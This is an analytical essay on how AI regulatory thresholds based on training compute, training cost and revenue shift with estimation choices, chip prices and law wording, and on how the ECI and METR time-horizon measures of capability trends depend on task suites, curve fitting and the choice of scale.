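The number of models a rule covers can stay steady even as the models it covers change substantially. Before February 2025, the largest model on Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest model's training compute would have been 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25 in one day. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have fallen below the new threshold, although neither had changed or become safer and they were among the most capable and widely used models at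 the time. Gemini Ultra would have stayed above it by a small margin.

Correcting a compute estimate can have the same effect as adding a new model. Even a "confident" estimate may be wrong by a factor of three. The table shows how many of the list's 25 models with numerical estimates the rule would cover if Grok-3's estimate were off by that much.

| Grok-3's training compute | Cut-off at one tenth | Models covered |
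| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP (a third of the estimate) | 1.5 × 10^25 | 19 |
| 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP (the estimate) | 4.6 × 10^25 | 6 |
| 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP (three times the estimate) | 1.4 × 10^26 | 2 |

A fixed threshold of 10^25 covers all 25 models in every row. If an agency first used the middle estimate and later learned that the lowest was right, 13 more models would come under the rule at once, 12 of them from companies other than xAI. Errors in other estimates also matter if they change which model is the largest. The upper hardware-based figure for GPT-4.5, 7.1 × 10^26 FLOP, is higher than the estimates for both Grok-3 and Grok 4.

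When frontier developers don't publish their training compute, the cut-off tends to be too low. With Grok 4 as the largest known model, the cut-off is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic has not published the compute of Claude Mythos 5, but some outsiders guess it is about 1.3 × 10^27. If the company confirmed that figure, the cut-off would rise to 1.3 × 10^26 and no longer cover GPT-4.5, which is listed at 6.4 × 10^25. The lower cut-off would also have been too low ever since Mythos 5's release. A developer just above the old cut-off would therefore have good reason to want its largest competitor to disclose, but that competitor would have little reason to do so because the rule covers it either way.

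## How price choices change the training cost trend

The cost of a training run is the amount of compute it used multiplied by the price per unit of compute, so uncertainty about either one makes the cost trend uncertain. If training compute grows fivefold a year and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year, cost grows by a factor of 5/1.5, or about 3.3, a year.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford University, is the most detailed public study of these costs. It combines data on 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by compute when it appeared, with 142 historical prices for buying or renting chips. Its estimates were most sensitive to the number of chip-hours, which could be off by a factor of 3, and the price of a chip, which could be off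 by a factor of 2 for graphics processors (GPUs), the kind Nvidia sells. If these errors are independent, they combine to a factor of about 3.7. If both make the estimate too low, the true cost could be six times as high.

### Three measures of cost

A developer still has its chips when a training run ends. Amortised cost therefore counts only the value the chips lose during the run, plus electricity. Cottier and colleagues assumed that chips lose value at the pace at which new chips improve, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a chip is worth 72 percent of its purchase price after one year. The hardware cost is then approximately

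value per chip at the start of training × 0.32 × chip-hours / 8,760,

where 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss (0.14 × ln 10) and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.

Cloud rental cost is a simpler measure, equal to chip-hours multiplied by an hourly rental price. Cottier and colleagues normally used the price for a three-year commitment, because large customers negotiate discounts from the list price. The resulting estimates were still about twice the amortised costs on average, since most leading developers own their chips or have private rental agreements.

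Full development cost includes staff, experiments, failed attempts and evaluation as well as the final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimated it for only four models. They put total compute at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final training run, with a median of 2.2. Staff made up 29 to 49 percent of full development cost with employee equity included, and 19 to 33 percent without it.

The table shows these measures for GPT-4, along with the price of buying the hardware outright. The rental figure assumes that GPT-4 had the average ratio of rental to amortised cost. The full development figure is inferred from hardware's share of the total, which was 47 to 64 percent across the four models.

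| What the figure counts | Cost of GPT-4 |
| --- | --- |
| Amortised hardware and energy, final training run | $40 million |
| Cloud rental, final training run | About $80 million |
| Amortised hardware, whole development | $90 million |
| Full development, including staff | About $140–190 million |
| Purchase of the training hardware | $800 million |

A $100 million threshold would have excluded GPT-4 on the first three measures and included it on the last two. Even with an agreed measure, it would have been uncertain whether GPT-4 crossed the threshold, because the study's 90 percent range for amortised costs on GPUs runs from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4.

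Few actual training costs are available to check the estimates against. Judging by Meta's training log, its OPT-175B model cost $1.98 million to train, compared with estimates of $1.5 million from rental prices and $0.7 million from amortisation. For BLOOM, a model from an international research project, Cottier and colleagues inferred a true cost of about $1.2 million, which was closer to their amortised estimate than to their rental-price estimate. Two small models are not enough evidence to determine which measure is better for the largest runs.

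### Similar growth rates, different levels

Although the cost measures differ by a factor of 20 for GPT-4, they give nearly the same growth rate. From 2016, amortised cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year (90 percent interval 2.0 to 2.9), cloud rental cost by 2.5 (2.1 to 3.1) and hardware purchase cost by 2.5 (2.1 to 3.0). Multiplying every cost by the same amount leaves the growth rate unchanged but shifts the date when the trend crosses a dollar threshold. At 2.4-fold annual growth, the trend reaches $100 million about nine months sooner if every cost is doubled, and more than three years sooner if every cost is multiplied by 20.

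The estimated growth rate is more sensitive to the treatment of Google's own chips, called TPUs. Google rents them out but doesn't sell them, so they have no purchase price. For one version, the TPU v4, Cottier and colleagues estimated a manufacturing cost of about $2,200 and a price of about $12,100 for a GPU of equal performance. They used the geometric mean of the two, about $5,200. When they left out models trained on TPUs, the estimated growth in amortised cost rose from 2.4x to 3.0x per year.

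Training on TPUs can also make models rank differently by cost than by compute. Google's Gemini Ultra used more than twice as much compute as GPT-4, by Epoch AI's estimates, but its amortised cost was only $30 million. The study's first version, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, attributes the low cost partly to Google avoiding Nvidia's markup and partly to the age of the chips, which had lost about half their value before training began. A cost threshold of $35 million would have covered GPT-4 but not Gemini Ultra.

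That first version, from May 2024, used 45 models instead of 41. It put growth in cloud cost at 2.6 times a year instead of 2.5, and growth without TPUs at 2.9 instead of 3.0. These revisions are small compared with the effect of the TPU choice. If costs grow from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, the most expensive run would reach $1 billion in late 2026 at 2.4 times a year, or in early 2026 at 3.0 times a year.

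Later estimates are higher. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, found costs growing 2.8 times a year for the largest models. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training costs were growing 3.5 times a year. Over three years, costs rise 43-fold at that rate, compared with 14-fold at the 2024 study's main rate of about 2.4 times a year. This doesn't show that cost growth has accelerated, because Epoch AI presents the new figure alongside the trend for frontier language models since 2020, while the older study covered all kinds of large models since 2016.

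The new figure fits Epoch AI's other estimates. Compute for frontier language models grows by a factor of 5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49, which implies that costs grow by a factor of about 3.4. But performance per dollar was almost flat through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If compute grew fivefold every year, costs would grow fivefold in a year when performance per dollar was flat and 2.5-fold in a year when it doubled. An analyst with only the latest year's cost data could mistake the effect of new chips for a slowdown in AI development.

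Company accounts provide a partial check. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. These totals include much more than training, so they don't show the cost of a single run. But a $100 million threshold is now low for the leading companies, since Anthropic spends about that much every day. The choice of price now matters mainly for smaller developers, whose training runs are closer to the threshold.

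### Chip rental prices in 2026

In July 2024, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) commented on a California bill with a $100 million threshold and expected that sum to buy more and more compute. The forecast was reasonable because compute prices had historically fallen by about 30 percent a year (Todd, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

Chip rental prices usually fall, but they rose in early 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100 rose from $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, as demand for AI services exceeded the supply of chips. Applying the usual decline of 30 percent a year to the October price would have given about $1.47 for March, so the actual price was 60 percent higher than the trend predicted. Prices for newer chips rose even faster. The investor Tomasz Tunguz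 cites an index on which the spot price of the B200, a Blackwell chip, went from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks.

The shortage also pushed two measures of training cost in opposite directions, though they had previously moved together. Suppose a developer did the same H100 run in October and again in March, on chips it already owned. The depreciation formula makes the second run about 13 percent cheaper, because the chips are five months older, but at contract prices it is 38 percent more expensive. Under the formula, chips steadily lose value as they age, but SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier.

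The current market price is also hard to find. Most large customers negotiate contracts privately, while public price lists mainly show short-term rentals. According to SemiAnalysis, providers often leave list prices unchanged for long periods and adjust them only after contract prices have changed. A cost estimate based on published prices can therefore be out of date from the start.

The average also depends on which chips it includes. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks posted prices at 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median hourly price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest chips and from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips from 2020 to 2023, but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older chips. Each median uses the listings available that month, so it can change when providers add or remove chips, even if no individual price does. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract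 Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted average designed to resist such changes. Even a good hourly index doesn't measure the price of compute, because a new chip can cost more per hour but less per operation.

### One training run on both sides of $100 million

Suppose a developer trains a model on 26,400 H100s for 90 days, or about 57 million chip-hours. If the chips average half their top speed of 990 trillion operations per second, the run uses just over 10^26 FLOP. The table shows the cost of this run under several pricing methods. The amortised figures are based on an assumed purchase price of $40,000 per chip, including servers and networking, paid one year before training. The lowest and highest listed prices come from IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (July 2026).

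| Price or measure | Cost | Over $100 million? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amortised hardware, final run | $61 million | No |
| Lowest listed H100 price, $1.38 | $79 million | No |
| Median posted price for 2020–2023 chips, November 2026, $1.60 | $91 million | No |
| One-year contract, October 2025, $1.70 | $97 million | No |
| One-year contract, March 2026, $2.35 | $134 million | Yes |
| Amortised hardware, whole development (2.2 times the final run) | $134 million | Yes |
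| Highest listed H100 price, $12.29 | $701 million | Yes |

The model is the same in every row. Comparing the two contract prices isolates the effect of the date. A rule based on contract prices would cover the run if it started in March but not if it started five months earlier.

A rule can limit this effect by requiring a model to exceed both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, because rising prices then can't bring in models below the compute threshold. At the October contract price, $100 million bought about 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP on H100s, so the cost test was slightly stricter than a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. At the March price, it bought only 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so every H100 run above 10^26 FLOP at the same efficiency cost more than $100 million, and the cost test no longer excluded any of them.

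### How laws define cost

California's SB 1047 combined the two tests. Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. An earlier draft had no cost test and also covered models expected to match what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024, according to Zvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. That wording would have kept covering the same level of capability as algorithms improved. The cost test that replaced it would have narrowed coverage as compute became cheaper, because the cost of the same training run could fall below $100 million.

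New York's RAISE Act began with a similar test, but the state replaced that test before it took effect. The table compares these versions with SB 53, the California law that followed SB 1047.

| Law or bill | Financial test | Price and date | What counts | Inflation adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over $100 million per model | Average market price of cloud compute at the start of training | Compute used to train the model | Yearly from 2026, by California consumer prices |
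| RAISE Act as first passed | Over $100 million per model | Average published U.S. cloud price at the start of training | Compute for the final training run | None |
| RAISE Act as amended, effective January 1, 2027 | Over $500 million a year, for "large" developers | No compute price | Gross revenue, including affiliates, in the previous calendar year | None |
| SB 53 | Same as the amended RAISE Act | No compute price | Same | None |

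An earlier wording of SB 1047 used prices "at the time of training", which could mean any day in a run lasting months. The revised wording fixed the price at the start of training, which removed that ambiguity and prevented later price changes from altering a model's legal status. The developer would still have had to make a "reasonable" assessment of the average price, and the bill did not specify which chips or contract lengths to include. Because many of the bill's duties applied before training, the developer would also have had to forecast how many chip-hours the run would need.

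SB 1047's inflation adjustment would not have accounted for changes in compute prices. At 3 percent inflation, consumer prices take about eleven years to rise as much as the H100 contract price did in five months, and they normally rise while compute gets cheaper. The bill would have let a state agency change the compute threshold starting in 2027, but not the dollar amount.

As first introduced, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered compute used in "training a model" at average market prices. The version that passed specified the final training run and published prices. Published prices are easier for a regulator to check but tend to lag behind the market. Counting only the final run can greatly reduce the reported cost. At the median ratio of 2.2 between total and final-run compute costs, a developer that spent $200 million on compute for a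 model would report about $91 million.

The first RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million. Its duties applied to "large developers", which had trained at least one frontier model and spent a total of over $100 million on compute for such models. Any company that had trained an ordinary frontier model automatically met the spending condition, so that condition mattered only for companies that had trained only distilled models.

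Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She signed amendments to the act on March 27, 2026. The new text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops the cost test and the separate rule for distilled models. It defines a frontier model by compute alone, including compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the new revenue test for large developers is identical to the one in SB 53.

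Revenue is much easier to measure than training cost, because companies already track it and no one has to choose a chip price. But it measures a company's sales rather than its models, so a developer could spend $1 billion on a training run before it had many customers and still have only the lighter duties. The threshold is also a political choice. California's legislators raised it from $100 million to $500 million while SB 53 was under discussion, according to the California State Assembly. The increase delays the heavier duties by about 14 months for a company whose revenue quadruples each year. Counting the previous calendar year's revenue delays them further. A company that earns $200 million in 2026 and $800 million in 2027 becomes a large developer only in January 2028.

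The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, revives the cloud-price test but sets no minimum amount of compute. A rise in rental prices could therefore extend the bill to training runs below 10^26 operations, which SB 1047's initial compute threshold would have excluded at any price.

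## What curve comparisons show about capability trends

Capability has no natural unit, so an analyst must first build a scale to tell whether AI models are improving faster than before. The debate mostly relies on two scales, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon. The time horizon, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses capability as the length of the tasks a model can complete.

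### Many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark can tell models apart only for a while. At first nearly all of them fail it, and before long nearly all of them pass. The ECI therefore uses item response theory to link benchmarks of different difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20 to 80 percent, a model's capability must rise by about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

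The formula lets us compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 130. An old model scores 73 percent on the easier benchmark, so its capability is 140. It scores 27 percent on the harder one, so that benchmark's difficulty is 150. A new model is tested only on the harder benchmark and scores 73 percent, so its capability is 160.

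Now a third model takes both benchmarks. It also scores 73 percent on the easier one but only 18 percent on the harder one, which suggests that the harder one has a difficulty of 155. A joint fit that weights the old model's and the third model's results equally puts that difficulty at 152.5. The new model's score rises to 162.5 and the old model's to about 141.3, because their results on the harder benchmark now count as results on a more difficult test. The gap between the two has grown from 20 points to about 21.3, although neither has answered a new question.

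The real index relies heavily on such indirect links. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built the original version from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. They suspect that the fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them yet. If so, later results could lower those difficulty estimates, and with them the scores of the models that had done best.

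The scale also needs a convention, because adding a constant to every capability and difficulty doesn't change any predictions, and neither does stretching the scale while flattening the slopes to match. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them. If a refit widens the underlying distance between these two models by 10 percent, a model that used to score 160 falls to 159.1, assuming its underlying lead over GPT-5 stays the same. This rescaling doesn't affect slope ratios. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that the two reference points may change.

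Revisions to individual scores have been small. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's score was 154.0 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and is 153.1 in newer data.

### The time horizon

METR uses the same S-shaped formula but puts human working time in the place of estimated difficulty. Its current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29 percent of the tasks it has no valid human time and relies on an expert's estimate, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Each AI model then attempts each task several times. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve it fits to the results:

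chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

The time a human needs for the task is t, β is the slope, and h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, values close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the model has a 70 percent chance of success on a 3-hour task and a 30 percent chance on a 48-hour task. Its 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 1.2 hours.

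A horizon of 12 hours describes the difficulty of the tasks, measured by how long they take people. It does not mean that the model can work alone for 12 hours, a misreading that METR (2026) has tried to correct.

METR fits each model's curve separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the horizons of older ones, whereas adding a model to the ECI may change every score. METR's older horizons do change when METR alters the tasks or the fitting method.

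### Eight curves, four measures

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimated that the best ECI score grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. That analysis assumed two straight lines joined at a breakpoint. In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether other curves would fit the data at least as well, and whether the result held on other measures.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50 percent horizon. The logarithm rises at a constant pace when the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Epoch AI built the other two measures with item response theory, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from version 2 of WeirdML.

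| Curve | Assumption about the pace of progress |
| --- | --- |
| Straight line | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others, each with its own level and pace |
| Piecewise line | Constant, or changing once at a breakpoint chosen from the data |
| Log-augmented line | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of the elapsed time |
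| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One version included only the models that set a record on release, and another included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two turned the records into daily values, one by carrying the best score forward and the other by drawing lines between records.

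A flexible curve almost always fits old data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted all the later values, then added one observation and repeated this. The earliest fits used data up to January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI ranked the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each fit's data ended. To test the ranking, it also repeated the comparison leaving out one observation at a time, or a tenth of the days in the daily versions. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5 percent of these trials counted as one of the best.

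Three of the four measures (the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index) showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Across these three, the curve that gave reasoning models their own trend performed best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. The broad conclusions held in all four versions of the data.

A straight line fit the WeirdML results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark, without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained their models for such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train on the results.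 They also overlap, since the FrontierMath benchmark contributes to both the ECI and the mathematics index. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measures would be.

The test was also somewhat easier than a real forecast. It left out later dates but used scores as they stood in 2026, which makes it what Orphanides and van Norden call quasi-real. Epoch AI chose the list of curves in 2026 too, and nobody forecasting in early 2024 would have thought of a separate line for reasoning models.

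### Why the winning curve doesn't settle the growth rate

Several curves with a rising pace fit the data nearly as well as the reasoning split, so Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate. Moss (2026) makes a similar argument about the time horizon alone in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*.

Suppose an index follows a broken line, rising by 8 points a year for 15 months and then by 15 points a year for 21 months. A quadratic curve whose pace climbs steadily from 6 to 18 points a year over the same three years never differs from that line by more than 1.4 points. A recent frontier model's ECI score has a 90 percent interval about five or six points wide, so the two would be hard to tell apart from the data. But the current pace is 1.9 times the starting pace on the broken line and 3 times on the quadratic. Over the next two years, the broken line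 gains 30 points and the quadratic 44. A rule that applies when the pace of progress has doubled would apply under the quadratic but not under the broken line.

It is also not clear that reasoning models caused the acceleration, despite the name "reasoning split". According to a comment on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, fitting a line with one breakpoint to METR's data puts the change around February or March 2024. That was months before OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, in September 2024. Several models without reasoning also lie on the faster trend.

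The Epoch AI trend data also indicate that progress probably sped up before reasoning models arrived, even though scores for the older models are very uncertain. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by 1.4 points in the thirteen months to April 2024, then by 10 points in the next eleven. GPT-4's interval is nine points wide, and the version from June 2023 scores four points below the one from March. Epoch AI notes that developers changed several things within a few months, including how much reinforcement learning they used and how much compute models could spend on an answer.

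In the same data, the latest growth rates are 14 points a year for the best reasoning models and 6 for the others. The latest record in the reasoning series is Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, with a score of 162.5 and an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The pace between successive records is far less stable, at 30 points a year from GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.4 Pro, 24 from GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro, and 6 from GPT-5.5 Pro to Fable 5. The series doesn't include unreleased models. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR has since examined Anthropic's internal models and put their pace at roughly twice the earlier one, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times.

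### When frequent releases look like progress

Companies now release frontier models much more often than they did in 2023. After GPT-4, almost a year passed before Claude 3 Opus set a new ECI record. From October 2025 to June 2026, models set a new record every six weeks on average. More frequent records reduce the lag in a score that is carried forward from one record to the next, and this reduction looks like extra progress.

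The ECI figures show roughly how large this effect is. With progress at 6 points a year and a record once a year, the carried-forward score is about 3 points too low on average. At 14 points a year and a record every six weeks, it is about 0.8 points too low. The shrinking lag therefore adds about 2 points to the 36-point rise since GPT-4. It can't explain the acceleration since 2023, but 2 extra points could matter a great deal in a comparison over a few months.

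Interpolating between records avoids this problem. If a developer releases three models at equal intervals, each 2 points better than the last, the interpolated line is the same as if it had released only the third. Interpolation also gives every day equal weight, whereas a fit to individual releases counts a month with three new models three times as much as a month with one.

However, daily values can make the trend look more certain than it is. Interpolating between thirteen record-setting reasoning models produces more than 600 daily values from only thirteen measurements. An analyst who treated the days as independent would calculate a standard error about seven times too small. Epoch AI reduces this problem by leaving out whole blocks of days rather than single days. Interpolation also assumes that capability rose evenly between releases, which nobody outside the companies can check.

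### A doubling time that depends on the starting year

METR originally found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR moved from version 1 of its task suite to version 1.1, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the results. The last column of the table divides the long-run doubling time by each row's doubling time.

| Models included | Task suite | Doubling time | Growth per year | Pace relative to the trend since 2019 |
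| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | Either version | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 1 |
| Since 2023 | Version 1 | 165 days | 4.6-fold | 1.2 |
| Since 2023 | Version 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 1.5 |
| Since 2024 | Version 1 | 109 days | 10-fold | 1.8 |
| Since 2024 | Version 1.1 | 89 days | 17-fold | 2.2 |

A rule that imposed a duty at twice the long-run pace would apply only in the last row. With data since 2024, changing the task suite would be enough to trigger it. All the ratios would be higher against a baseline that ended in 2022, because the trend since 2019 includes the recent models too.

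The long-run figure barely changed, partly because METR reused the old scores for models from before 2023. The newer trend changed because horizons fell for models at its start and rose for models at its end. They fell by 35 and 57 percent for two versions of GPT-4, and rose by 55 percent for GPT-5 and 11 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Calculated from only the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the doubling time fell from 172 to 151 days. The doubling time of the fitted trend fell further, partly because METR included different models in each version.

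METR attributes most of the changes in horizons to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, and thinks the new ones probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The new suite is probably better, and most of the revised horizons lie within the old confidence intervals. But METR calculates those intervals as if it might have drawn an entirely different set of tasks, and the two suites share many tasks, so a revision within the old interval can still be surprisingly large.

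### Too few hard tasks

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can solve and tasks that it can't. As models have improved, the shortage of suitable tasks has shifted to longer tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to four hours, only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has human completion times for only five of them, and no task is longer than 30 hours.

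Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the results gave little evidence of where its abilities ended. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the model's 12-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling every 131 days, the gap between those limits is about 16 months of progress.

When a test has few hard tasks, the estimated time horizon depends more on the shape of the fitted curve. METR showed this by changing Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes. The model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though it now had more successes. A few surprising failures on easy tasks force the formula to fit a shallow curve, which reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and reached 50 percent at a shorter one.

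Several other reasonable formulas that METR tried lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raised their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15 percent of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7.2 hours, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of AI research tasks. At the same doubling time, that difference equals about three months of progress. Because METR's estimates of human task times are noisy, the tasks listed as longest tend to be ones whose length it has overestimated. METR's rough correction for this lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by another 25 to 40 percent. A mistake in the fitting software, which METR corrected in March, had inflated recent horizons more than older ones.

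Most of these choices have the largest effect on the newest models. Most of the alternatives lower those models' 50 percent horizons, which would make recent progress look slower. METR still considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of formula.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its May 8, 2026 update added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR had logged no later update by October 6, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The most widely cited capability trend therefore contains little information about the second half of 2026.

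The task suite can still measure longer 80 percent horizons, as Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. In the spring, Todd used Anthropic's internal version of the ECI to predict an 80 percent horizon of about 6 hours for Mythos Preview. The measured value was about 4 hours, as Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. That is still more than three times Opus 4.6's figure. But the 80 percent horizon is also the horizon that changes most with the choice of formula, so switching to it avoids the shortage of hard tasks but makes the results depend more on the shape of the curve.

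### Steady on one scale, faster on another

Even with perfect measurements, whether progress is speeding up would depend on the choice of scale, which is arbitrary. Suppose the best model has an ECI score of 140 this year, 150 next year and 160 the year after. The table shows this progress in three ways, assuming that the first model has a horizon of one hour and using Epoch AI's rule of thumb that 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon.

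| Scale | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Second year's gain relative to the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECI | 140 | 150 | 160 | 1 |
| Time horizon | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | 4 |
| Expected score on ARC-AGI | 25% | 72% | 95% | 0.5 |

Progress is steady when measured in ECI points, four times as fast in hours, and half as fast in ARC-AGI scores. All three scales rank the models in the same order. The objection therefore affects rules about growth rates but not rules about whether a model has reached a given level, because a model stays on the same side of a threshold when the scale is stretched and the threshold is adjusted to match.

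Defenders of the ECI can answer that its unit has a consistent meaning, because one more point changes the logarithm of the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same amount however capable the model already is. In that sense, a step from 100 to 110 is as large as a step from 140 to 150. But this is an assumption built into the logistic formula. A different S-shaped curve might fit the benchmark scores about as well and space the models differently. Equal changes in the odds of passing a test also don't necessarily mean equal changes in usefulness or danger.

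The time horizon has the same problem, although measuring in hours makes it look more concrete. In plain hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12) was larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. Few people would accept that, so METR's trend uses the logarithm of the time horizon, which treats each doubling as an equal step.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty for AI models. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which they fitted to 26 models' results. The curve is close to straight in most places but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve also predicted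 results on withheld tasks better than the straight line.

This criticism casts more doubt on the interpretation of the horizon than on the published trend. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, so METR's logarithmic chart is close to a chart of ability on its own tasks, even if the hours on the axis are unreliable. Nobody knows whether the relationship stays nearly straight beyond 30 hours, because there are no tasks that long.

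Time horizons on METR's tasks also don't translate directly to ordinary work. Naam compares horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data on real tasks inside AI companies. At 80 percent success, the real tasks were about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustments, and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

### Fixing the scale in advance

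Fixing the scale in the rule before the results arrive can partly answer the objection. The rule would specify the tests, formula, unit and baseline years. It would then be clear from any given dataset whether the pace has doubled, and neither a company nor a regulator could switch to a more convenient scale afterwards. Bank regulators did much the same when they set λ at 400,000 for the credit gap, although economic theory does not require that value.

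This makes the ratio well defined, but it doesn't show that a duty should begin at a ratio of 2. Regulators could at least base the banking rule on past crises. To justify a limit in ECI points per year, a regulator would need some evidence that risks grow with ECI points rather than with hours or benchmark scores.

A capability scale is also hard to keep fixed for long. If a rule had frozen METR's first suite in March 2025, the suite would have stopped working at about the time the rule needed it, because it had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. On that suite, the upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate, compared with 2.3 times on version 1.1. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as "nearly saturated".

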